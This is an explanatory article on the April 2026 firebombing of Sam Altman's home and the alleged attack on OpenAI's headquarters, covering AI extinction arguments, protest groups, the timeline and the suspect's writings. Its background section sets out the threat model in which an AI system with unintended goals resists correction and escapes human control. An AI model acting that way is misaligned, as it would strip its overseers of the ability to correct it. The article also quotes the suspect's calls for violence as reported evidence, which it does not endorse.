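# The Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's San Francisco home, April 2026

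## OpenAI, Sam Altman and the dispute over AI risk

Sam Altman, whose San Francisco home was attacked with a firebomb on 10 April 2026, is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Altman dropped out of Stanford University in 2005, started Loopt, a location-sharing company, and later ran Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and coaches start-ups. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory with Elon Musk and others. He became its chief executive in 2019.

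OpenAI's main products are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can write, answer questions and produce computer code. The public mostly uses them through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The company also sells a coding tool, Codex, and lets other businesses build on its models. When it announced a funding round on 31 March 2026, ten days before the attack, OpenAI (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, revenue of $2 billion a month and a valuation of $852 billion.

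Altman was the AI executive people outside the industry were most likely to recognise. OpenAI's ChatGPT had brought generative AI to a mass audience, and he spent the spring of 2023 explaining it to governments, touring 22 countries and testifying before a US Senate subcommittee. That November OpenAI's board dismissed him for not being "consistently candid", then reinstated him five days later after employees and investors protested. By early 2026 consumers boycotting ChatGPT were criticising him by name.

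### The argument that AI could kill everyone

Part of the hostility towards OpenAI comes from people who think its work could end in human extinction. Their claim is that advanced AI systems may escape human control and kill everyone. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, lay out the reasoning behind it, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, defends a very similar version in MIRI's *The Problem*. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

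1. AI progress will not stop at the human level. In the board game Go, programs went within about a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one. A system that is good at AI research could also help to build its own successor, which would speed things up further.
2. Very capable systems will pursue goals. Any long and difficult task requires something that keeps working towards a result and finds a way round obstacles, much as a chess program does whatever its opponent tries. This needs no feelings or desires.
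3. Developers do not know how to give a system exactly the goals they intend. They adjust its behaviour through training, without being able to inspect what they have produced, and a system can behave well in tests for the wrong reasons.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and controls more resources. A system with the wrong goal would therefore tend to resist correction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for this is instrumental convergence.
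5. If such a system were far more capable than people, they could not take back control once it acted against them. Humanity would die out because it was in the way, or because the system had other uses for what humans need to live.

No step in the argument depends on the machine being malicious. The argument also does not cover every way AI might cause a catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues treat separately the danger that people use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, which does not require a machine to have its own goals.

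Estimates of how likely this is vary widely. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments do not step in soon. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the most cited researchers in the field, has given a figure of 10% within twenty years and, on another occasion in 2024, more than 50%. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answered a broader question about the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave much higher figures than the rest, but MIRI's estimate is still far above the typical researcher's.

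Probably the most influential objection comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a "normal" technology. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) notes that they compare it to electricity and reject talk of it as "a separate species". According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to their essay, they expect the large economic and social effects to arrive slowly, because inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting organisations to rely on it are processes with different timescales. They also expect people and institutions to keep control, and consider the usual idea of "superintelligence", AI that far surpasses humans at everything, incoherent. If they are right, no system will suddenly outclass everyone, and society can find and fix mistakes along the way, as it did with earlier technologies.

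ChatGPT reached 900 million weekly users in under four years, which is some evidence against the expectation of slow change, though asking a chatbot for help is very different from giving it control of a power grid. The main disagreement is about whether people will be able to correct failures and try again. Narayanan and Kapoor think they will, but MIRI argues that some failures would appear only once a system was already too capable to correct, so developers would have to succeed on the first attempt that mattered.

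### Warnings from the companies themselves

Altman and other AI executives have, like their critics, expressed concern about the risks of AI. When OpenAI launched in 2015, Altman said that concern about AI safety, including existential risk, was part of the reason for founding it. On 30 May 2023, a group of researchers, executives and other public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The statement is a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did four of his senior colleagues at OpenAI and the heads of two of its chief rivals, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

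The statement contains no probability and no call to stop building, which presumably helped people with very different views to sign it. Altman's signature commits him to taking the danger seriously, but not to MIRI's forecast or to the view that his own company should close. It also gave campaigners an argument that they have used ever since. Stop AI, a protest group that wants a permanent ban, tells the public that the companies "themselves admit" a real chance of extinction and carry on regardless. In September 2026, five months after the attack, Altman publicly backed a call from Amodei to slow the development of advanced AI.

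### Other reasons for opposing AI

The loudest campaign against OpenAI in the weeks before the attack was about war and surveillance, not extinction. In late February Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Within hours of the talks breaking down, Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement to put its models on classified military networks. A boycott called QuitGPT followed. Farrant (2026) reported in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that its organisers accused Altman of accepting a "corrupt deal" for profit and planned a protest at OpenAI's headquarters for 3 March. They claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken part, a total that combines cancelled subscriptions, shared posts and website sign-ups.

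Altman took questions about the agreement on the social network X. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, Altman conceded that the "optics don't look good", while OpenAI maintained that it had used a different route to secure the same limits Anthropic wanted. QuitGPT advised users to switch to other chatbots, including Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, whereas people who fear extinction want those companies to stop as well.

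Worry about work is much older. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies anti-technology extremism, drew a comparison with the Luddites, the English textile workers who turned against machinery in the 19th century. He told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that they objected to the unchecked introduction of machines that disrupted their lives, and turned to violence after nobody heard their concerns. Writers, actors and artists complain that companies train models on their work without permission and then sell a product that competes with them. Data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, use a great deal of electricity and often water. Nearby residents may oppose one because of their bills or the noise, even if they have no opinion about chatbots.

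Distrust of the companies is part of several of these complaints and is also a complaint of its own. Distrust of Altman draws on his 2023 dismissal, and a New Yorker profile in 2026 reported that former partners at Y Combinator mistrusted him. Some of the industry's sharpest critics reject the extinction argument altogether. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, whose views Swoboda and colleagues discuss, regards it as a distraction from the harm AI does now, promoted by people who invest heavily in AI companies. On this view, Altman would have added to the distraction by signing the 2023 statement.

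These motives can overlap in one person. Lubrano suggested to Goldman that AI brings together many separate fears about technology, because the same tools are used in warfare, employee monitoring and the policing of demonstrations. But an attack on an AI company or its chief executive does not by itself show which motives the attacker had.

### PauseAI, Stop AI and the word "doomer"

Two protest groups with similar names came under scrutiny after 10 April. The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, and the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Its name echoes an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. The second group, PauseAI US, is a separate organisation led by Holly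 Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology.

PauseAI wants a worldwide halt to the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, until people know how to build it safely and "under democratic control". It would prefer to achieve this through a treaty. PauseAI (2024) proposed an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, which would have to approve large training runs. No developer could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, without a guarantee of safety. Narrow tools, such as software that looks for cancer in medical images, would be exempt. OpenAI had moved well past GPT-4 by the spring of 2026, so the proposal, read strictly, would have applied to its newest models.

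The group uses conventional methods: petitions, lobbying, public education and legal demonstrations. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a protest on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. Under PauseAI's code of conduct, protesters promise to remain nonviolent and obey the law. They also promise "action over doom", which means concentrating on what people can do about the danger.

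Stop AI grew out of a dispute within PauseAI over the promise to obey the law. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in the group, wanted to break the law openly and peacefully to draw attention to the cause. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Kirchner and Reichstadter launched Stop AI in 2024. Its members have blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested some of them for it. In November 2025, during a criminal case against members, someone from the defence served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. UnHerd (2026) contrasted these tactics with those of the older AI-safety movement, which has mostly tried to influence companies and governments from the inside.

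Stop AI also goes further in its demands. It calls for a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that is more capable than any one person across all fields) and for the destruction of existing general-purpose models. The group does not think that anyone could ever prove such a system safe, so a pause would have no end point. It would also let members of a profession vote to keep AI tools out of their work, and it objects to mass surveillance and to training on copyrighted material.

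Both groups' written rules reject violence. Stop AI promises that "We will never turn violent" and says it will condemn anyone who does. It cites research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth on the success of peaceful movements and hopes to bring 3.5% of the population into active protest. In the same text, Stop AI argues for accepting arrest by saying that criminal records do not matter "if we're all dead". Critics have asked what else people might conclude from stakes that high. Stop AI has since removed both founders, one of whom, Kirchner, disappeared in late 2025.

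Both organisations condemned the attack on Altman's home and said that the suspect had never been a member. He had, however, joined public online forums that each of them ran. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) denies involvement and says that everyone, including Altman and his family, deserves to be safe.

Opponents often call people in this movement "doomers", a usually hostile label for someone who thinks that extinction by AI is likely. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and critic of the movement, used it in her comments to Goldman to describe Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The word does describe his forecast accurately. Many speakers apply it more loosely to anyone who mentions the risk, whether they put the chance of extinction at 5% or above 90%. It also suggests despair,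 which PauseAI's rule about "action over doom" is meant to discourage. Within three days of the attack, a Fortune (2026) headline had described the accused man as a 20-year-old "AI doomer".

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), Daniel Moreno-Gama of Spring, Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in the early hours of 10 April 2026 and fled. Prosecutors allege that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building and kill anyone inside. They say police found him there with incendiary devices, kerosene and a document advocating the killing of AI executives. He faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property by means of explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of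 OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that he also faces a state charge of attempted murder. He is presumed innocent unless convicted.

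## What happened on 10 April, hour by hour

Most of what is public about the attack comes from the people prosecuting Moreno-Gama. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) gives the fullest account. Alexis Villalobos, an FBI special agent who investigates domestic terrorism, swore an affidavit, a written statement under oath, on 13 April to show a judge that there was probable cause to charge Moreno-Gama. The agent relied on police reports, witnesses and security footage, and left out facts that the judge did not need for that decision, so events missing from the affidavit may still have happened. State prosecutors, the police and the press have filled in some of the gaps, and they disagree on several points.

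### The journey to San Francisco

Villalobos wrote only that Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas to California. State prosecutors alleged that he made the journey with a knife, a gun, ammunition and a list of targets, and acquired several containers of kerosene, according to the SF District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026). At a bail hearing in May, the prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, said he had planned for weeks to rent a car, get the gun and ammunition, drive to California, find Altman and his business, and buy the kerosene. The judge, Kenneth Wine, also referred to the "lengthy" time Moreno-Gama had spent preparing, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. Wine was deciding only whether to release him before trial.

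Moreno-Gama had reached San Francisco by 6 April. He lived in the Houston area, roughly 1,900 miles away by road, so if he drove, he must have left by about 4 or 5 April.

The San Francisco Chronicle obtained records showing his movements over the next three days, which Maxwell (2026) summarised for the local news site SFist in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. On 6 April he checked into the Union Square Plaza Hotel in central San Francisco. He spent the night of 8 April at a La Quinta Inn in Redding, more than 200 miles to the north, then came back and checked into the Union Square hotel again on 9 April, less than a day before the attack.

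When Maxwell's report appeared in June, the authorities had not said why the suspect went to Redding or what he did there. Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters are both in San Francisco, so it is hard to see how a night in the far north of California would have helped a plan to attack them. He may have gone to meet someone or buy something, or he may have been having second thoughts.

### The fire at the gate

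Altman owns two neighbouring houses in the Russian Hill area. Villalobos wrote that at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at them, starting a fire on top of one house's driveway gate. Nobody was hurt. Cameras at the property recorded the attack. The U.S. Department of Justice published stills that, according to its captions, show him walking up with the device, throwing it and running away.

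Other sources give slightly different times. The SF District Attorney gave 3:30, and The Next Web's *Police arrest 20-year-old after Molotov cocktail thrown* gives "around 3:40". OpenAI's security team told employees it happened at approximately 3:45, in a message that Mission Local (2026) quoted from Wired. The differences are small and probably due to rounding. The best supported time is 3:37, because Villalobos gave it under oath and the FBI had the footage, though the agent also called it approximate.

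Reuters' *Suspect arrested after Molotov cocktail attack at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* (2026) gave a much later time for the throw, 4:12 a.m., which is almost certainly a mistake. NTD's *Man Arrested After Molotov Cocktail Attack* (2026), which relayed more of the police statement, gives around 4:12 as the time officers responded to the fire. OPB's "about 4 a.m." probably comes from the same confusion.

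If both 3:37 and 4:12 are right, about 35 minutes passed between the throw and the police response, a long time for a firebombing in a large city. One likely reason is that the fire was already out. DW, citing the Chronicle, reported that security guards at the property had extinguished it before firefighters arrived, and The Next Web also credits the guards. KQED reported that police went to the house for a "fire investigation", which is consistent with the emergency seeming to be over. It is unclear from these reports who called for help, or when.

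OpenAI's message to its employees said the device "landed nearby and extinguished", as if it had gone out by itself. The account in which guards put it out is more specific and so more believable, although the news reports that contain it may all rely on the Chronicle. OpenAI's security team wrote the message within hours of the attack, presumably in part to reassure colleagues, and may have left out details.

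Accounts also differ on what the bottle hit. Villalobos placed the fire on the gate, and Associated Press journalists, whose report OPB published, thought from the stills that the bottle had landed on top of the metal gate and started a small fire there. In July, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that prosecutors said the suspect threw it "over a fence". Both could be true if the bottle struck the top of the gate and then went over. More importantly, none of these accounts describes the house itself catching fire. The state charges are consistent with this, since they include arson of a gate, a completed crime, as well as attempted arson.

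The defence has emphasised how limited the damage was. Diamond Ward, the deputy public defender representing Moreno-Gama in the state case, said that there "appears to be some damage to a gate", according to KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*. OpenAI also called the damage minimal in its message. Prosecutors do not claim that it was extensive. Trevisan argued that it was "frankly luck" that nobody died, and the District Attorney's office alleges that Moreno-Gama chose an hour when Altman would be asleep.

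Most press reports mention only one home, but Villalobos, the agent, described two residences and treated them as a single location. The agent's account is the better one to rely on because Villalobos specified that Altman owns both and identified the one with the burning gate. The two counts of attempted murder correspond to two people, not the two houses. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins alleges that Moreno-Gama tried to kill Altman and a security guard at the property.

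### The attack on OpenAI's headquarters

The person who threw the bottle left on foot. According to Villalobos, Moreno-Gama arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away in the Mission Bay district, at approximately 5:00 a.m., around 80 minutes later. A person can walk three miles in about an hour, so he could have walked the whole way, or he could have gone back to a car and waited somewhere.

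Stills in the criminal complaint allegedly show him there, taking kerosene out of his backpack, approaching the glass doors with a chair and striking them, and holding the kerosene as security staff come towards him.

The guards told investigators that the suspect said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Villalobos reported this "in sum and substance", a legal phrase meaning that the agent was giving the gist of what the guards heard, not the suspect's exact words. The guards' recollection is the only public evidence of the threat, whereas the chair and the kerosene are on camera.

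He does not seem to have entered the building. The District Attorney's office says security stopped him as he tried to break in, and KQED reported that police arrested him outside. Villalobos described no fire there, and nobody at the offices was hurt. The state charges over the incident at the offices are attempted arson of an occupied building, attempted criminal threats and possession of a flammable or combustible substance.

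Police received a call at 5:07 a.m. about a man threatening to burn down a building, according to NTD. Responding officers detained him immediately and formally arrested him after further investigation. Several police vehicles were still in the area at 9:30 a.m., when witnesses spoke to Mission Local, and tape closed off the scene. By about 1 p.m., the man was in San Francisco County Jail.

### How police identified him

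Police were called to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour after they responded to the fire at Altman's home. The Associated Press' *Police arrest a suspect in a Molotov attack* (2026), published that day, reported that officers recognised the man at the headquarters as the suspect in the earlier fire. There are two accounts of how they recognised him.

According to NTD's account of the police statement, officers at Altman's home immediately broadcast a description of the suspect across the city, and the man in Mission Bay matched it. Mission Local instead reported that the department had emailed every officer a photograph of the suspect, and that officers recognised him from it. Mission Local obtained the photograph and published it with the face blurred.

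Police may have used both the broadcast description and the photograph. The description is the safer explanation for the arrest, because it comes from the police and would have taken only moments to send. To use the photograph, officers would have had to get an image from the cameras and circulate it in under an hour, which is possible but quick. Mission Local also wrote that the arrest came "a couple hours later", which does not fit the times in the same article.

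The clothing also differs. The man in Mission Local's photograph wears a light-coloured hoodie and sweatpants, while OPB described the person in the FBI's stills as wearing a dark hoodie and trousers. Infrared cameras, which are common in home security systems, may explain the difference because they can make dark fabric look pale at night. This can't be confirmed without the original footage.

This matters less because the case does not depend on a hurried match between a description and a man in a hoodie. Villalobos compared the footage from the two places and concluded that Moreno-Gama "appeared to be the offender" at both. The document that police took from him contains a statement that he had killed or attempted to kill Altman, and someone, apparently Moreno-Gama, emailed a similar version to people at his former college in Texas the same day. Ward's public comments have been about Moreno-Gama's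 mental health and the seriousness of the charges. In the coverage of the hearings from April to July, the defence does not suggest that police arrested the wrong man.

### What police recovered

Villalobos wrote that officers at the headquarters took incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a blue lighter and the document from Moreno-Gama. The agent did not give the number of devices, but if the plural is accurate, Moreno-Gama still had the means to start at least two more fires after the one at the gate.

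The list does not include the knife, the gun or the ammunition that he allegedly brought from Texas, or the rest of the kerosene. Police may have found some of these elsewhere, or Villalobos may have left them out as unnecessary. FBI agents also spent several hours at the suspect's home in Spring on 13 April.

The federal charge of possessing an unregistered firearm refers to the incendiary bomb, not an ordinary gun, because federal law counts destructive devices as firearms that the owner must register. The federal firearms agency told the FBI that Moreno-Gama had nothing listed in the national register.

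### The gun in the hotel room

On 12 April, two days after the arrest, a housekeeper at the Union Square Plaza Hotel found a gun in a room registered to Moreno-Gama. Maxwell wrote that the hotel called police "back", which suggests that officers had been there before. They may have searched the room and missed the gun, or they may have come only to ask about the booking.

The gun at the hotel was not one of the three firearms that police seized in another incident the same day. Early on 12 April they responded to possible gunfire in Russian Hill, detained two other people and seized the three firearms at a separate address, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026).

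The gun the housekeeper found may well be the one Moreno-Gama allegedly brought from Texas. The District Attorney's office made that allegation on 13 April, the day after her discovery, but did not say where the gun was. If it is the same gun, it supports the prosecution's claim that he travelled armed. It is harder to reconcile with Trevisan's statement at the bail hearing that he wanted to kill the people in the house "or to flush them out and kill them when they left", because he would presumably have taken the gun with him to do that. He might have meant to use the knife, had a second gun, or changed his mind during the night. But on the public evidence, the gun is a better sign of what he was prepared to do when he left Texas than of what he intended at the gate.

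### The woman who telephoned the hotel

The records the Chronicle obtained also raised the possibility that someone helped Moreno-Gama. On 8 April, the day he left for Redding, a young woman telephoned the Union Square Plaza Hotel and asked for a late checkout on his behalf. In June, Maxwell reported that police were trying to identify her and considering whether Moreno-Gama had coordinated the attack with another person.

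The call shows that somebody knew where he was staying and that he was about to leave, but very little else by itself. A friend, or someone he had met in the city, could have made it without knowing about an attack, and people planning a crime together might not want hotel staff to remember a second voice. But the unexplained night in Redding began the same day, and if the caller knew why he was going there, she could be an important witness even if she did nothing wrong.

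The rest of the evidence does not point to a second attacker. Villalobos described one person at Altman's home and one at OpenAI, and concluded that they were the same man. Any accomplice would therefore more likely have helped with the preparations than taken part on the night. ABC7 San Francisco's coverage of a hearing in the state case on 8 July, almost four weeks after Maxwell's report, mentioned no accomplice. There is no sign in coverage up to that date that police had identified the woman or ruled her out.

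## What Moreno-Gama wrote and posted

The document that police took from Moreno-Gama at OpenAI's headquarters is the most direct evidence of a motive for the attack. FBI agent Villalobos describes it in four paragraphs of the affidavit, quoting a few phrases and summarising the rest. Its full text is not public, and RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), an opinion article from 1 May, noted that the FBI had still not released it.

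Moreno-Gama also left essays, chat messages and a podcast interview, none of which the affidavit mentions. Journalists and the groups whose forums he used have linked this material to him.

### The document

Villalobos wrote that Moreno-Gama had "apparently authored" all three parts. The first is titled "Your Last Warning", followed by his name. In it he stated that he "killed /attempted to kill" Altman. The odd wording makes sense if he wrote it before the attack, when he could not know the outcome. State prosecutors believe he wrote the text before he left Texas, according to KTVU. If they are right, the sentence is more a statement of intent than a confession. It would still be a serious problem for the defence, which says he had no desire to harm anyone. But the sentence concerns only Altman, so prosecutors will presumably need other evidence for the second count of attempted murder,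 which concerns the security guard.

He also wrote that since he was going to urge other people to kill and commit crimes, he had to "lead by example" and show that he was sincere. By this reasoning, the attack was partly a way to make people take the text seriously. The same part lists names and addresses, apparently those of AI companies' board members and chief executives, and of investors. This may be the "list of targets" that the District Attorney says he brought from Texas. He included investors, so he seems to have blamed the people who fund AI as well as those who build it.

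The second part is called "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". Villalobos summarised it in one sentence, as a discussion of the "purported risk" AI poses to humanity. That summary does not show which version of the extinction argument Moreno-Gama accepted, how soon he expected extinction or whether he thought anything short of violence could prevent it.

The third part is a letter to Altman, "if you make it". Moreno-Gama wrote that if Altman survived "by some miracle", he would take it as a divine sign that Altman should redeem himself. The letter is probably the best evidence in the affidavit of what he expected, because someone who planned only to frighten Altman or damage a gate would not call his survival a miracle. The religious language implies that he saw Altman as a guilty man who could still change, not just as an obstacle.

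People at Moreno-Gama's former college received a similar version by email, apparently from him. Villalobos did not identify them or say what time the email was sent. Unless Moreno-Gama had scheduled it, he must have sent it before his arrest, either before the fire at Altman's home or on the way from there to OpenAI.

The email suggests that he wanted readers besides Altman and the police. If he had only carried the document, the authorities could have kept it to themselves, as they have largely done. He sent it to a college and not, as far as anyone has reported, to a newspaper or an online forum, so he may have wanted people who knew him to understand what he was doing. If the emailed version included the list of names and the call for others to act, he was trying to recruit people or at least to spread the list; otherwise, the email would be closer to a farewell.

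### How he came to fear AI

Moreno-Gama described his views in late January 2026, when Longview, a podcast company, interviewed him remotely for its series *The Last Invention*. He was 19, working part-time and taking community college classes. He got his first iPad at about 10 and started following politics before his teens through videos by the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro. He got into fights in comment sections under an anonymous username. He later supported Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator.

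He was still at high school when ChatGPT appeared, and at first he was in awe of it, according to The Independent's *Sam Altman suspect called for ‘Luigi’ing some tech CEOs’ months before attack* (2026). Then he discovered the videos of Yudkowsky, the MIRI co-founder. He told Longview that he was drawn in mainly by the arguments of Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy, an entrepreneur who campaigns on AI risks. He thought their opponents mostly had no good answers. He had hoped that Yudkowsky was "kind of wrong", but came to believe that very few of Yudkowsky's main criticisms had been refuted. Narayanan and Kapoor, among others, had published detailed replies by then.

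He admitted that he had become "annoying" about the subject. He thought other people were unconcerned out of ignorance, and that they would band together to stop AI if they knew what he knew.

Accounts from people who knew him offline add little about his beliefs. His parents described him as a very caring person who had never been arrested and had, until very recently, been working hard at a restaurant and attending college classes. Neighbours in Spring spoke about the family rather than him, calling the homeowners "very nice people" who were active in their church (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*).

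### Thirty-four messages on PauseAI's server

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public server, a group of chat rooms on Discord, in about the spring of 2024, when he was 18. He posted 34 messages there before the attack, roughly one every three weeks.

He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", according to findings by Weiss-Blatt, the critic of the movement, reported in The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). The name comes from Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, in which the Butlerian Jihad is an ancient war that ended with humanity destroying its thinking machines and banning new ones. The reference is to a violent crusade, but the name is weak evidence that he meant to hurt anyone, because *Dune* is very widely read and its ban on thinking machines is an obvious allusion for anyone who wants AI stopped.

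He wrote his best-known message on 3 December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." According to Weiss-Blatt, a moderator then warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. PauseAI describes what seems to be the same exchange more mildly. It says that none of his messages explicitly called for violence, but that moderators flagged one as "ambiguous" and warned him out of caution. PauseAI does not quote that message. If it was the December one, the two accounts are compatible, because the message does not mention violence but the moderator thought it might hint at it.

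Sources differ more over his connection to PauseAI. Drawing on Weiss-Blatt's findings, The Decoder at first called him a likely "Pause AI follower", then added PauseAI's denial that he was an activist. PauseAI says that he held no role, took part in no campaigns, attended no events and received no support. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate American organisation, told Goldman that the server was distinct from the channels her group uses for organising, and that he "didn't get any further in onboarding". Both groups have an obvious interest in playing down the connection, but nobody has produced evidence of a closer one, and 34 messages in two years is not much for a committed member. Calling him an activist therefore overstates his involvement, though he was certainly more than a passing visitor. Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that PauseAI also confirmed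 he had posted on the server in the weeks before the attack, so the warning did not drive him away.

The December message is hard to interpret by itself. PauseAI exists to persuade people to act, so a member who wrote that it was time to do so might have meant a march or a letter to a politician. The word "actually" suggests he meant something else, since it implies that the group's existing activities did not count. The second reading looks more likely in hindsight, but a moderator in December had only that one sentence, and a warning seems a reasonable response to it.

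PauseAI banned him after news of the attack. A moderator started to delete his messages, as the group usually does after a ban, but stopped once PauseAI realised that investigators might need them. The group has not said how many messages the moderator had already deleted.

Discord banned him on 13 April for "off-platform behavior", OPB reported. The phrase refers to what he had allegedly done elsewhere, so the ban is not evidence that his messages broke Discord's rules.

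### Stop AI's forum and the podcast interview

Moreno-Gama also joined the Discord server of Stop AI, the group that favours civil disobedience. He introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says that someone answered with a firm yes and that he never posted there again. The group has as much reason as PauseAI to present itself well, but Longview's reporters saw the question independently. They noticed him because of it and contacted him before the interview in late January, so he must have asked it by then.

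When one of the reporters privately messaged him to ask what he meant, he replied that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs". This refers to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with murdering Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024. The reply is Moreno-Gama's most explicit reported statement about violence from before April. He made the remark privately to a journalist, but RealClearMarkets places it in "online chats" and argues that the seeds of his radicalisation were visible to anyone paying attention. Other members of the two servers could have seen his question about violence and his message about midnight, but both are much vaguer.

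He was more careful in the interview, where he appeared under the pseudonym "Discord Dan". He said that he understood the frustration of people who might advocate attacks on technology executives, but that violence was "not practical" and "not worth it". He said people should first exhaust peaceful means, such as protests, sharing information and appearing on podcasts. When the host asked whether people should stop extinction by whatever means necessary, he paused for a long time and declined to comment. Asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because one person would not make much difference.

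He also said he disagreed with what Mangione did, but found it "interesting" that many people had been able to excuse it. He thought few people would carry out such an attack on the creators of AI, even if some felt that way.

Longview's host places him in a small, hardline group who believe the time has come for violence. The private message supports that description, but much of the interview does not. He knew he was speaking to journalists, so he had a reason to hold back. Even so, his reasons for rejecting violence in the interview were mostly practical. He said that peaceful methods had to come first, which leaves open what should happen if they fail, and that one killing would achieve too little. In the document, he presents his own attack as an example for others to follow, which offers an answer to the second objection. This is some evidence that he had changed his mind about tactics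 more than about principle, although he may have been telling the interviewer what he thought was safe to say.

### "A Eulogy for Man"

Between January and March 2026, Moreno-Gama published six long posts on the newsletter platform Substack. In "A Eulogy for Man", from which The Decoder printed extracts, he argued that contact between a more advanced civilisation and a less advanced one has often led to conquest and genocide, so it makes no sense to create something more advanced than humans. He blamed "a few insecure men at the top" for doing it anyway, as fast as possible and with few safeguards.

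This argument is looser than MIRI's. Conquerors wanted land, labour and gold, but the analogy does not explain why an AI system would want anything. Instrumental convergence is meant to explain that. The essay also puts more weight on individuals, whereas MIRI's argument applies whoever is in charge. If a handful of men have already made the choice for everyone, as Moreno-Gama claimed, it becomes easier to think of them as the problem.

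He then asked whether people should lie back and let it happen. He answered with two "archetypes", the Warrior and the Martyr. He described the Warrior as someone prepared to kill as well as die for an idea, and asked readers to follow the spirit of both on behalf of those who could not defend themselves. He ended the essay with a farewell, saying he hoped to meet the reader again in a different life.

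The essay goes further than anything else Moreno-Gama is known to have written in public before the attack, because in it he approved of killing for an idea and asked other people to admire such killing. A reader in February could still have taken the ending for the melodrama of a frightened 19-year-old, since the extracts do not name a target or describe a plan, and writers have long praised warriors and martyrs.

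RealClearMarkets reports that in other posts he accused Altman of grave crimes without offering evidence. He also used terms from AI research, including "agentic misalignment", which Anthropic's researchers popularised in 2025 for cases in which an AI system acting on its own works against the people who deployed it. He had evidently read some of the research, or at least people who discuss it. RealClearMarkets suggests that the essays indicate what the unreleased document, "Your Last Warning", is like. That is plausible for the part on extinction, but the essays don't show what else the document contains, and he seems to have written it with the attack in mind.

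His tone "hardened over time", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*, which quotes him calling the development of AI "a race to the grave". The attack makes that overall direction hard to dispute, but the dated evidence does not show a steady change. He recommended protests and podcasts in an interview almost two months after his December message about midnight.

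### Motive, influences and timing

If Moreno-Gama wrote the document, he stated in it that he believed AI was about to cause human extinction, held Altman and other executives responsible, and wanted to start a campaign of violence against them. The essays and messages fit this motive. The published passages are about extinction and the men he blamed for it, not jobs, copyright, data centres or OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, although he may have cared about those as well. His hostility to Altman also seems to have been partly personal.

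It is much harder to say who or what persuaded him. He credited Yudkowsky, Tegmark and Leahy with convincing him that AI was dangerous, but did not say that any of them had convinced him to attack someone. Yudkowsky condemned the attack. The only person he is known to have mentioned as a model for the method is Mangione, who had nothing to do with AI. He was struck by the public's reaction to that case, which may have led him to expect sympathy. None of this settles whether he would have turned to violence without the extinction argument, or whether the groups and writers who spread it share any blame.

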